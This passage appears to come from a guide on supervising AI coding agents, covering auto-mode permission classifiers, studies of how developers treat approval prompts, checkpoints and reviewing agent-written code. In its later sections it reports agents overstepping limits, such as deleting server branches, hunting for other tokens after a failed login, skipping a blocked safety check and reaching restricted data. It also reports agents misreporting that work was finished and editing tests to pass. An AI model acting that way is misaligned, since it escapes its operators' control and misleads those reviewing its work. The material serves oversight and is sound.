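Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It also doesn't list the dangerous commands or say how many distinct commands there were, so outsiders can't judge how hard they were to spot. The result needs independent replication, ideally with commands that someone outside Anthropic has chosen.

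The artificial setting probably made the testers do worse than developers would at work. They weren't working in their own codebases, had nothing to lose and wanted to finish a paid session. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31 percent of respondents said they were more careful with permission requests at work than on personal projects. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made the testers more careful. But developers would have to block more than six times as many commands as the testers did to match auto mode, and it's hard to believe the setting accounts for a gap that large.

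The choice of commands is a bigger problem. A classifier can recognize a clearly dangerous command without knowing much about the task. Many real mistakes are harmless commands run in the wrong place, such as adding the index to the live database instead of the test one. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, more developers had stepped in over changes they hadn't requested than over a risky command the agent was about to run. Developers know what they meant, so they may be better at spotting these mistakes than the testers were at spotting dangerous commands, but the experiment didn't measure this.

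Anthropic had been more cautious before the experiment. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The experiment is consistent with this, but suggests that few people work that carefully, at least in an artificial setting.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval and auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10 (for example, deleting rows from a production database). Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4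 percent of those with auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic checked.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flagged. For example, 10,000 sessions in each mode might include 63 with serious unintended harm, all of them flagged. If the systems also flagged 937 harmless sessions in manual mode and 2,562 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3 percent and 2.4 percent. Auto mode would look more than twice as safe even though it prevented no more harm than manual mode. The bias could also run the other way and hide some of auto mode's benefit.

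The two groups of users may also have differed. Auto mode was opt-in at the time, and someone working on a live database may have kept manual approval because the work was risky. Sessions with manual approval could also include commands that ran without a prompt because the user had set a broad allow rule. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions, so readers can't tell how precise the percentages are. The comparison agrees with the experiment, but on its own it is weak evidence that auto mode causes less harm.

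### How auto mode judges an action

Claude Code lets the agent read files, search, and edit files inside the project folder without a check by the classifier, because version control makes those edits easy to review and reverse. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. Because edits inside the project folder skip this check, auto mode can't prevent one that breaks the customer feed, and the developer has to find that mistake in review.

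According to Anthropic, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could bias it toward approval, or tool output, which could contain injected instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse at catching overeager actions.

The drawback is that the classifier lacks facts the agent has learned. Suppose the agent adds the index through a connection called "orders", and a settings file shows that this is the live database. The classifier receives the command and the developer's request but not the contents of the settings file, so it can't determine which database the command would change. It may still block the command, because it is instructed to treat any action as unauthorized unless the developer has authorized it.

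The classifier first runs a quick check that errs toward blocking, and then a slower check reconsiders whatever the first flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first check alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of harmless calls. Adding the second reduced this to 0.4 percent, but dangerous actions also got through more often.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. In March 2026, the first check missed 6.6 percent of them and the full classifier missed 17 percent. With only 52 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the full classifier's miss rate runs from about 9 to 30 percent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out actions that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for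 a classifier to catch too.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

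This weakness matters for vague requests because they give little indication of what the user has agreed to. "See what you can do" doesn't mention the database, whereas "Add the index on the test database only" gives the classifier something definite to compare the command with. Yan cites an independent stress test of auto mode by Ji and colleagues, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded what the user had authorized when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

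Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved changes to the code. In tests with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, this and other changes reduced the miss rate from 12 to 7 percent. The attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, according to Anthropic, so the 7 percent doesn't replace the 17 percent figure.

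When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. By then the run has already gone wrong several times, so it is a good time for the developer to read what the agent has been trying to do before answering the next prompt.

### How developers treat permission prompts

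Independent surveys also suggest that people approve many actions without looking closely. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they did this for seven types of action, and 64 percent said they often did it for at least one. The most common type was access to the internet or connected services, which 36 percent said they often approved without close review.

Among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer can therefore review code strictly and still approve actions with little scrutiny. People who inspected diffs, however, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings.

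Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of those aware of at least one incident or worrying practice, 70 percent often did so for some type of action, compared with 43 percent of those who reported none. This may be because people who use agents more hear about more incidents and see more approval prompts. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but they couldn't adjust for the number of prompts. Whatever the cause, warning developers about incidents is unlikely to be enough to make them review actions closely.

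The 61 percent figure is also less alarming than it sounds, because it includes anyone who often skips close review for even one type of action. Skipping it can be sensible for routine, low-risk commands. The survey didn't measure whether the approvals led to harm.

Salerno and colleagues asked 107 people about permission requests. Of these, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another stopped caring after seeing similar requests repeatedly. But about 77 percent took more care with requests to write, delete or gain more privileges, and 64 percent looked more closely at unexpected requests.

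These answers are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experiment. In the same survey, 70 percent said they paid close attention to permissions. The testers in the experiment were different people in a different setting, but someone who feels attentive may still miss a dangerous command. Self-reports can show which requests people consider important, but they don't reliably show how many bad ones people would block.

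### Asking a person after the model objects

Yan compared three ways to supervise an agent in an experiment with 113 people who had no software background. Each person oversaw a simulated day of 18 agent actions involving email, travel, purchases and personal data. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. The third group first set an "allow", "ask" or "never" rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

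| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| Model passes on doubtful actions | 10 | 53.9% |
| User sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

For the second group, the model flagged all seven excess actions and asked the participants about them, and they approved 46 percent. If the model had refused everything it flagged, none of the excess actions would have gone through, but it would also have blocked three actions that the task needed. A good classifier can lose much of its value if a person can approve whatever it flags with a click.

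Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, because Yan counted an action as excessive if the task didn't call for it, even if the person welcomed it. More than 80 percent of people in the first two groups allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight. Far fewer agreed to a public post about their trip.

Setting rules in advance didn't protect people better. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was already working. They then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. The experiment can't show why this group approved more. Some of its participants joined after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar among the smaller number Yan had assigned at random. People in all three groups reported high control, so feeling in control is weak evidence that an arrangement protects them.

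The people who approved every action blocked about 60 percent of the excessive ones, far more than the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and each person saw only 18, seven of them excessive, so anyone reading them would soon have learned to expect problems. In Anthropic's experiment, a single dangerous command appeared among many ordinary ones, which is closer to what a developer faces. This suggests that the wording, number and mix of prompts all affect how well people review actions, though the experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each matters.

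### Confirming at milestones

A milestone lets the developer judge a piece of work instead of a single command. For the export, the agent could stop after timing both paths, before it adds the index. The developer would then decide from the timings whether loading orders is the slow part.

Zhou and colleagues worked out when pausing the agent for the user to check its work saves time. In their model, a mistake spoils every later step, so once the user finds it, the agent must repeat everything from the mistake onward. Checking more often means less work to repeat, but each check takes time. The model calculates the expected time for every possible set of checkpoints to find the fastest.

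A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose a run has 10 steps of two minutes each, and each step has a 95 percent chance of being right. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the first five steps is:

*1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23*

If the developer checks after step five and finds a mistake, the agent avoids wasting 10 minutes on the other five steps. With a 23 percent chance of an early mistake, the expected saving is 0.23 × 10 = 2.3 minutes, so a one-minute check is worth it. If each step is 99 percent reliable, the chance drops to 5 percent and the expected saving to half a minute, so the check takes more time than it saves.

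The researchers tested their checkpoints with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, the checkpoints cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred them. Checkpoints saved about 29 percent of the time when the agent made its mistake early and about 2 percent when it made it in the middle, but added 4.5 percent when the mistake came late.

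These figures probably overstate the average saving, because every run in the comparison contained a mistake. Under the accuracy rates that Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would have had none, and in those runs a checkpoint only takes up time. The tasks also didn't involve coding, where finding a mistake can take much longer than checking a shopping cart. An early check is probably still worth more than a late one in coding, so the developer should put the first milestone right after the agent has gathered its evidence.

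Because the model measures only time, not irreversible damage, Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

### Learning when to ask

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns from a developer's past decisions when to stop and ask. Whenever the developer approves or refuses something, the agent updates its estimate of whether it needs to check with them about similar changes. The estimate depends on things like the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has refused similar changes. The developer can also set limits that the learning can't override.

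The idea fits what some engineers want. In a survey of 21 engineers by the same researchers, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected came up.

The evidence that Hedwig works is thin. The researchers invented a cautious developer, trained Hedwig on that person's supposed decisions and gave it two small tasks with 11 file changes. A language model judged that four of the changes needed a check-in. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, with the same preferences written in its context file, asked about two of the four. With another invented developer, who was willing to approve almost everything, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. The researchers ran each test once and haven't tried the system with real users.

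Learning from approvals also has a more basic problem, which is that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference, as Salerno and colleagues warn. If Hedwig learned from testers like Anthropic's, who approved about 95 percent of dangerous commands after 50 prompts, it could learn not to ask them about dangerous commands. Hedwig also records how carefully the developer reviews changes, which might help, but it doesn't yet consider whether an action can be undone. A safer version would learn only from approvals of reversible actions and keep asking about the others.

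### Decisions that still belong to a person

For most of the export work, auto mode with one or two milestones seems better than a prompt for every action. The developer is unlikely to catch much by approving the fortieth test run, and can use the time to examine the timings instead. A few actions still justify stopping for a person:

- changing a live system or its data
- deleting or overwriting something that the team can't easily restore
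- sending code or customers' data outside the company
- giving the agent or another account more access
- doing something that the approved plan rules out

In auto mode, the developer has to arrange these stops deliberately, because the classifier may allow an action without asking anyone.

If a developer would always refuse an action, as with the production password, they should forbid it or remove the agent's access instead of having the agent ask for approval. In Yan's experiment, a "never" rule for private information would have blocked every excess action in that category without affecting the task, but only 10 of 35 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask".

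When a person does have to decide, the prompt should contain enough for a real decision. Many prompts show little beyond a command, and "create index" looks the same whichever database it would change. A better prompt might contain:

- **Action:** Add an index to the orders table.
- **Where:** The live database, which has 40 million orders.
- **Side effects:** New orders may have to wait while the index builds.
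- **Undo:** Remove the index. Delayed orders can't be put right this way.
- **Approved plan:** "Add the index on the test database."

Here the second and last lines conflict, and a developer can notice that without understanding the command. The line about undoing the change also matters, because Salerno and colleagues found that people consider whether they could reverse an action. They recommend that prompts include this information.

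The harness should fill in as much of this as it can from the command and the actual connection, because the agent's own description may be wrong. The most common error Zhou and colleagues saw in their first study was a mismatch between what an agent said it was doing and what it did. In one case, the activity list recorded that the agent had selected July 4, but the screen showed July 9.

Wu and colleagues offer as a hypothesis for future studies that such prompts lead developers to make better decisions, but nobody has shown this yet. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action, including the amount or recipient, and those asked to approve each action still let 40 percent of the excess actions through. Clearer prompts will probably help most if they are also rare.

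The developer should also be able to say what a refusal covers. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and carried on another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still staying within his limits. If the developer refuses the command that adds an index to the live database, the agent might try the same change through a script. The developer could rule that out by replying "Don't change the live database by any route", or let the agent continue by replying "Not this command, but find another way".

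## Reviewing the finished code change

Suppose the timings favored the index and the developer let the agent go ahead. The agent reports that the nightly export is faster and that all tests pass. Its diff changes 640 lines in nine files. About 100 of those lines belong to the export, the feed and the script that adds the index, and another 60 are tests. The other 480 rewrite the module that produces customers' invoices, which nobody had mentioned.

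### What to review against

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the most common way to review agent-written code was to compare it with the requirements (63 percent), ahead of inspecting the diff (56 percent). Comparing code with requirements only works if somebody has set them. A reviewer with a full specification can check the change against it point by point, but an instruction like "The nightly export is slow. See what you can do" leaves very little to check against, because any change that speeds something up would satisfy it.

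The developer should set the criteria for judging the change when approving the plan, because once they see the result, it starts to influence their criteria. For example, a run that finishes 40 minutes earlier looks like a success if nobody has said when customers need their files. The approved plan for the export sets a 6 a.m. deadline, bans changes to the contents or row order of any file, and lists the code the agent may edit.

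Developers will still notice new requirements when they see the finished work. They can add these to the plan and ask for another round. The risk is that a new requirement quietly replaces an old one. For example, if the plan required the last file by 6 a.m. and it arrives at 6:20, the requirement might become "noticeably faster".

### Scope, behavior, tests, code

It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least time and could make later ones unnecessary.

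| Step | Question | In the export case |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Did the agent change only what the plan allowed? | Compare the list of changed files with the plan |
| Behavior | Does the software do what the plan promised? | Time a full run and compare every customer's file |
| Tests | Would the tests fail if the change were wrong? | Read the new tests and any edits to old ones |
| Code | Is the remaining code correct and easy to maintain? | Read about 100 lines |

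**Scope.** Git can list the changed files with the number of lines changed in each, so this check takes about a minute. It covers only the code, and the developer has to check separately what the agent did elsewhere. Here the list shows that the agent changed 480 lines in the invoice module. The rewrite might be an improvement, but if the team merges it together with the index and invoices go wrong next week, undoing the change would remove the index too. It is better to ask the agent why it rewrote the module and have it take the rewrite out, which removes three-quarters of the diff before anyone has read it closely. If the export needs one corrected function from that module, the developer can extend the plan to cover that function.

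**Behavior.** The developer runs both exports on the test database before and after the change. The new run would meet the deadline, and 239 of the 240 customers' files match exactly. The remaining file, from the feed, contains the same orders in a different row order. Neither the diff nor the feed's query mentions row order. The database happened to return the rows by order number until the new index led it to return them by date. Without a one-line fix, the customer's import program might have failed.

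**Tests.** The agent wrote a test for the feed, and it passed. However, the test sorts both lists of orders before comparing them, so it would pass even if the rows were in the wrong order. The developer asks for a test that compares the files exactly, then temporarily removes the one-line fix to confirm that the new test fails without it. The developer should also look for edits to older tests. In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) advises reading changes to tests more carefully than changes to the code, because an agent may change what the software does and then alter the test to match.

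**Code.** One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues first gets an overall picture of the diff, then reviews the most important areas the agent modified and leaves smaller things for last. Another has the agent diagram how data moves through a large pull request, to check whether the main parts connect correctly. The agent can make mistakes in the diagram, just as it can in its account. For the export, the script that adds the index deserves the closest reading because it will eventually run on the live orders table.

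This order can also save the developer from reviewing everything again when the agent makes corrections. The file comparison is already set up, so the developer can rerun it, check the list of changed files and read only what differs from the previous diff.

### What developers find hard

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 2 percent of respondents said that reviewing agent-generated code was generally not challenging. Fifty-five percent had difficulty with large changes or changes across several files, and 51 percent found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. When asked which problems they often met when working with agents, 41 percent said agents claimed to have finished while parts were missing or broken, 41 percent said agents over-engineered solutions, and 39 percent said they got output that was plausible but wrong.

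The first two checks help with some of this. Checking the scope can shrink a large change, and running the software can expose a missing part, whatever the agent claims. Over-engineering is harder to catch that way. Instead of adding one index, the agent might have built a configurable system for managing indexes across the whole database. The export would be just as fast and every test could pass, but someone would have to maintain the system for years. Only reading the code would reveal the extra system. In the survey, 65 percent of respondents had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time, and 57 percent paid more attention to whether a change was unnecessarily large or complex when the pull request contained a lot of AI-generated code.

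These answers describe only developers' perceptions of code from agents. Large changes by colleagues are hard to review too, so the survey can't show how much worse agents make the problem. The amount of code seems to matter, since 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce.

### Passing tests as evidence

Some of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Their main reason was speed. One explained that it was easier to look at test results and try again if something wasn't working than to go through the code. They also used failed tests to identify which parts of the code to examine. Another developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the test cases, they could treat the source code as a "complete black box" and let AI regenerate it whenever the requirements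 changed.

That would depend on tests that capture everything people want from the software, and several interviewees acknowledged that relying on test results works only if the tests are good. Most developers don't seem to go this far. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 38 percent said they relied on automated tests or similar checks when reviewing agent-generated code.

Tests are weaker evidence when the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests, because the agent also decides what results the tests should expect. If it assumes that row order doesn't matter, both its code and its test will ignore row order. If the agent had never found the feed, it wouldn't have tested the feed, and the developer would have seen the same report that all tests pass. An agent can also run its new code and save the output as the expected result. Such a test will detect later changes, but it can't show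 that the original output was right.

The agent's tests are still useful because they can catch crashes and careless mistakes and protect the code when someone edits it later. But to learn whether the agent understood the task, the developer needs an expected result from another source. For the export, last night's files are a good source because the old code produced them. Tests that the team wrote before the change are also independent of the agent's understanding, provided the agent hasn't edited them. They rarely cover the new requirement, though. If neither source covers it, the developer can write down the expected result for a few cases and let the agent turn them into tests.

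### Would maintainers merge changes that pass?

Even tests based on people's own work can miss a lot. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared test results with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written changes from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

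The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and would have merged only about 68 percent of them. METR used this figure as the baseline, so if maintainers would merge 34 percent of a model's changes, METR counts that as half the human rate. After this adjustment, maintainers would still not merge roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

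Some of the rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else in the codebase or didn't fix the original problem, even though they had passed the tests. Failing the tests was much stronger evidence than passing them. Maintainers also looked at failed changes for 27 issues and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change. A developer can therefore usually send back a change that fails good tests without reading it, but passing doesn't justify merging a change.

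The study probably overstates the problem for current agents working with a developer. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and each agent had one attempt, whereas people normally revise their code after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems and doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents, and the tasks were small, with human-written fixes that changed about 17 lines on average.

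In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended another benchmark because SWE-bench Verified was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its problems or solutions in training. Contamination matters less for METR's result than for ordinary benchmark scores because METR compared how the tests and the maintainers judged the same changes. A model that remembered the accepted fix would presumably have satisfied both.

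The 68 percent baseline means that maintainers would have sent back about a third of the changes their own projects had accepted, even though they rated the human-written changes, on average, as 90 percent of the way to something they would merge. Two careful reviewers can easily disagree about the last 10 percent, which is another reason to agree on the criteria before the diff arrives.

### What happens when the number of changes doubles

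Suppose a developer spends five hours a week reviewing 10 changes, or 30 minutes on each. If the number of changes grows to 2.09 times as many, the same five hours have to cover about 21 changes:

*300 minutes ÷ 20.9 = about 14 minutes each*

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. A reviewer with 30 minutes for 35 lines can spend almost a minute on each line, while one with 14 minutes for 61 lines can spend about 14 seconds.

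In total, the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. He and colleagues found that the company coped mostly by moving review to AI:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

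The typical reviewer submitted about three reviews with comments per month throughout, but the number of changes they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, so these figures don't measure how closely anyone looked. But they suggest that reviewers had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review and that the extra changes got less of it.

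Yet the usual signs of trouble did not appear. The researchers describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell from 91 to 85 percent. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) stayed about the same. One possible explanation is that much of the earlier human review wasn't catching serious problems, so the company lost little by dropping it.

But neither measure is very sensitive. A high merge rate means little once reviewers approve more easily. Teams often fix a mistake with another change instead of a revert, as the export team probably would if the feed's row order changed. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, adoption multiplied bug fixes per developer by 2.6 and all pull requests by 1.8. They can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones. They conclude that quality did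 not suddenly collapse, but they don't rule out slower damage. The company also paid for AI tools without limits and had many new repositories, so results may differ at other companies.

### Do people review AI-written changes less closely?

In open-source projects, people often merge changes written with an agent without any recorded review. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) compared pull requests that people wrote with an agent and those they wrote alone, in the same projects over the same period. Among merged pull requests, 79 percent of those written with an agent had no review or comment from another person, compared with 19.8 percent of those written alone. Pull requests written with an agent also merged faster. For contributors with no earlier code in the project, the average merged pull request took about four hours with an agent and nearly four days without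 one.

Newcomers usually get the most feedback, but newcomers working with agents got the least. Gao and colleagues suspect this is because people use agents for the easiest tasks, but they didn't test this. Their count also covers only recorded feedback, so a maintainer who read the diff and merged it without comment would look the same as one who never opened it. By contrast, nearly all pull requests that agents submitted on their own received some human feedback, and projects merged only 55.3 percent of them.

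Other studies give mixed results on speed and attention. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from all five agents merged faster on average than those from people, but those from four of the agents received more comments. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests received about 9 percent more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer, and took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organizations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so it may come mostly from a few people who submit many pull requests.

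Teams also seem to choose which changes to merge without review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some pull requests this way. Among pull requests from agents, 69 percent of test changes went unreviewed, compared with 41 percent of refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) and 25 percent of bug fixes. For human-written pull requests, the share stayed between 8 and 14 percent across types. Skipping review is sensible for low-risk changes, but it is a poor choice for tests if the team relies on them to approve everything else.

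Labeling code as AI-written may not lead to a more thorough review. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked developers' eyes as they reviewed human-written code, some of which was presented as AI-generated, to separate the effect of the label from any difference in the code. According to a summary by Salerno and colleagues, developers looked at the labeled code for longer and changed their strategy, but they didn't review it more thoroughly overall. They also behaved differently from how they said they intended to. This matters because few projects have rules for AI-assisted contributions, and Gao and colleagues found that those that do mostly ask contributors to disclose that they used AI. Disclosure may have other benefits, but reviewers still need to know what to check.

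### Does someone have to read every line?

One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues reads and approves every line the agent writes. Coworkers base decisions on this developer's knowledge of how the code works, so being unsure what a line does would be "extremely problematic". Another developer sometimes reviews agents' code more strictly than a coworker's when the code is going into an existing system.

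The best argument for reading everything is that a test or demonstration finds only the problems someone thought to look for. A person reading the export code might notice a password in it, or a query that works today but will fail when a customer has no orders. Someone also has to answer for the code after it is merged. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 46 percent of respondents worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs.

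Willison (2026) argues that developers need to verify a change with confidence, which sometimes means reading every line, but that reading every line was never the most effective way to validate software. For example, a developer could read all 640 lines of the diff and still miss the problem with the feed's row order, because it comes from a query the agent didn't change. A developer who compared the files would find it immediately.

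Osmani thinks there is already too much code for people to read all of it, and that they should save their attention for changes that could do serious harm. Many of the figures he cites come from companies that sell tools for reviewing code or measuring developers' work, as he partly acknowledges, but the overload that He and colleagues measured supports his point about volume. People who do read all the code may not understand all of it. Half of the survey's respondents said they sometimes approved agent-generated code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

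The two sides disagree mostly about ordinary changes to software that other people depend on. Several developers in the interviews let agents work freely on prototypes, and Osmani wants a person to examine any change to something like a payment system. For ordinary changes, it seems reasonable to read every line where a mistake would be hard to notice or undo, and to rely more on other checks for the rest. In the export case, this means reading the index script and the changes to both exports, which might take 20 minutes. If an important change is too large to read in full, the developer should send it back and ask for smaller ones.

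### What can replace some of the reading

Small commits make careful reading possible, and each one is easier to understand and undo. Osmani recommends telling agents to produce them, and the developer can ask for them in the plan, for example one for the index and another for the feed's row order. Splitting the work doesn't reduce the number of lines to review, though, and two commits that each look fine can fail together, so someone still has to run both exports with all the changes in place.

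A demonstration can replace much of the reading a developer would do to understand what the code does. Osmani would require the submitter to state the purpose of a change, include the test output and prove that the code ran before anyone reviews it. The proof should come from the harness or the developer's own run, because agents often claim to have finished when they haven't. A demonstration covers only the cases it includes, so comparing one night's files wouldn't reveal a problem with a month-end export. It also can't show whether the code will be easy to maintain.

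A second AI can review every change without getting tired. Osmani cites Anthropic's claims that its review tool raised the share of the company's pull requests that got a substantive review from 16 to 54 percent, and that its engineers marked under 1 percent of the tool's findings as wrong. The second figure suggests that most of the findings are worth reading, but it doesn't measure how many problems the tool missed.

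Osmani also describes a trial in which an engineer ran four AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. Together they flagged 617 places in the code, and 93.4 percent of those places were flagged by only one tool. Osmani concludes that a team should use two reviewers that work differently. The tools may well complement each other, but some of what they flagged may have been trivial or wrong. The small overlap also means that a developer who used only one of the tools would have missed many of the places the others flagged, so a clean report from one AI reviewer is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

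AI reviewers can also make the same mistakes as the first agent, especially if they use related models. Osmani warns that they rarely notice a requirement that nobody wrote down. For example, the diff for the export doesn't show that row order matters to one customer. The developer should therefore also give the second AI the approved plan and access to the codebase, and ask it specific questions, such as which queries the new index could affect. Even if it finds no problems, the developer should compare the files and read the index script.

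## Finding what the agent did outside the code change

By now the developer has compared every customer's file and read the index script, and the code looks right. But the agent may have done other things along the way. It could have ended a colleague's query on the shared test database to make room for the index, or deleted some old export branches from the team's server because they looked abandoned. A diff records only changes to the code, so the developer has to look elsewhere for effects like these:

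| Effect | Example from the export | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Data deleted | Old export records removed to speed up a test | Database log, row counts |
| Secret read | A file with a password opened | Action log |
| Service contacted | A timing report sent to a public site | Action log, network log |
| Job stopped | A colleague's query ended | Database log |
| Branch removed | "export-old" deleted from the server | Activity record of the code-hosting service |

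The best place to start is usually the action log, the record of every tool call an agent made in a session. Few developers seem to use it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 20 percent of respondents (41 of 203) said they logged or audited agents' actions, while 63 percent required approval or a warning before risky ones. Some of the other 80 percent may open a log when something breaks and not think of that as auditing. They would still miss actions that don't break anything, such as reading a password or posting a file publicly.

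Approving an agent's actions in advance is a poor substitute for checking them afterwards when developers approve without looking. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

### How a request grows into something else

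Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which agents misbehaved. In entries from the log, an agent deleted branches from a server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic has published five examples adapted from it.

Three of the five examples begin with a missing detail. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which could mean the copies on the user's computer or the ones on the team's server. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by name and issued a command to delete them. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though that job could have belonged to someone else. In the third example, an agent needed to share a debugging script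 and prepared to post it on GitHub Gist, a site for sharing code, though nobody had said who was allowed to see it.

The other two begin with an obstacle. When a login failed partway through a task, an agent searched settings and configuration files for other tokens that might work. When a safety check blocked a software release, an agent retried with an option that skipped the check.

A more precise request, such as "Delete the merged branches on my laptop," would probably have prevented the first three by leaving the agent less to guess. It would help less with the failed login or the failed check, because the request may have been clear and the agent may have treated finishing the task as more important than the obstacle. For those, the developer needs an instruction about obstacles, such as "If a login or a check fails, stop and tell me."

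Missing details and obstacles can also combine. In one case that auto mode stopped at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, during a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a cluster runs software. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

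Other unintended actions succeeded. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved websites run by US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal, but a developer who reviewed only code would not have known about these actions.

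### Overeager actions and honest mistakes

Anthropic distinguishes two ways an agent can do harm while trying to help. In an overeager action, the agent understands the goal but takes a step the user wouldn't approve, such as using a login it happened to find. In an honest mistake, the agent is wrong about what a resource is or who else depends on it. It might mistake a shared database for a private test copy, or a colleague's branch for its own.

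Suppose the agent ended a colleague's query on the test database. That was an honest mistake if the agent thought the query was one of its own earlier timing runs, but overeager if it had looked up the owner and found the colleague's name. A reviewer can often tell which happened from the action log, which shows what the agent looked up before ending the query. Auto mode's classifier can't tell because it doesn't receive the results of tool calls.

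Clear names and separate test systems make an agent less likely to end someone else's query by mistake, but they do little to stop an agent that knows the query isn't its own. Stopping that agent requires an explicit limit or a login that can't end other people's queries.

### Replit, July 2025

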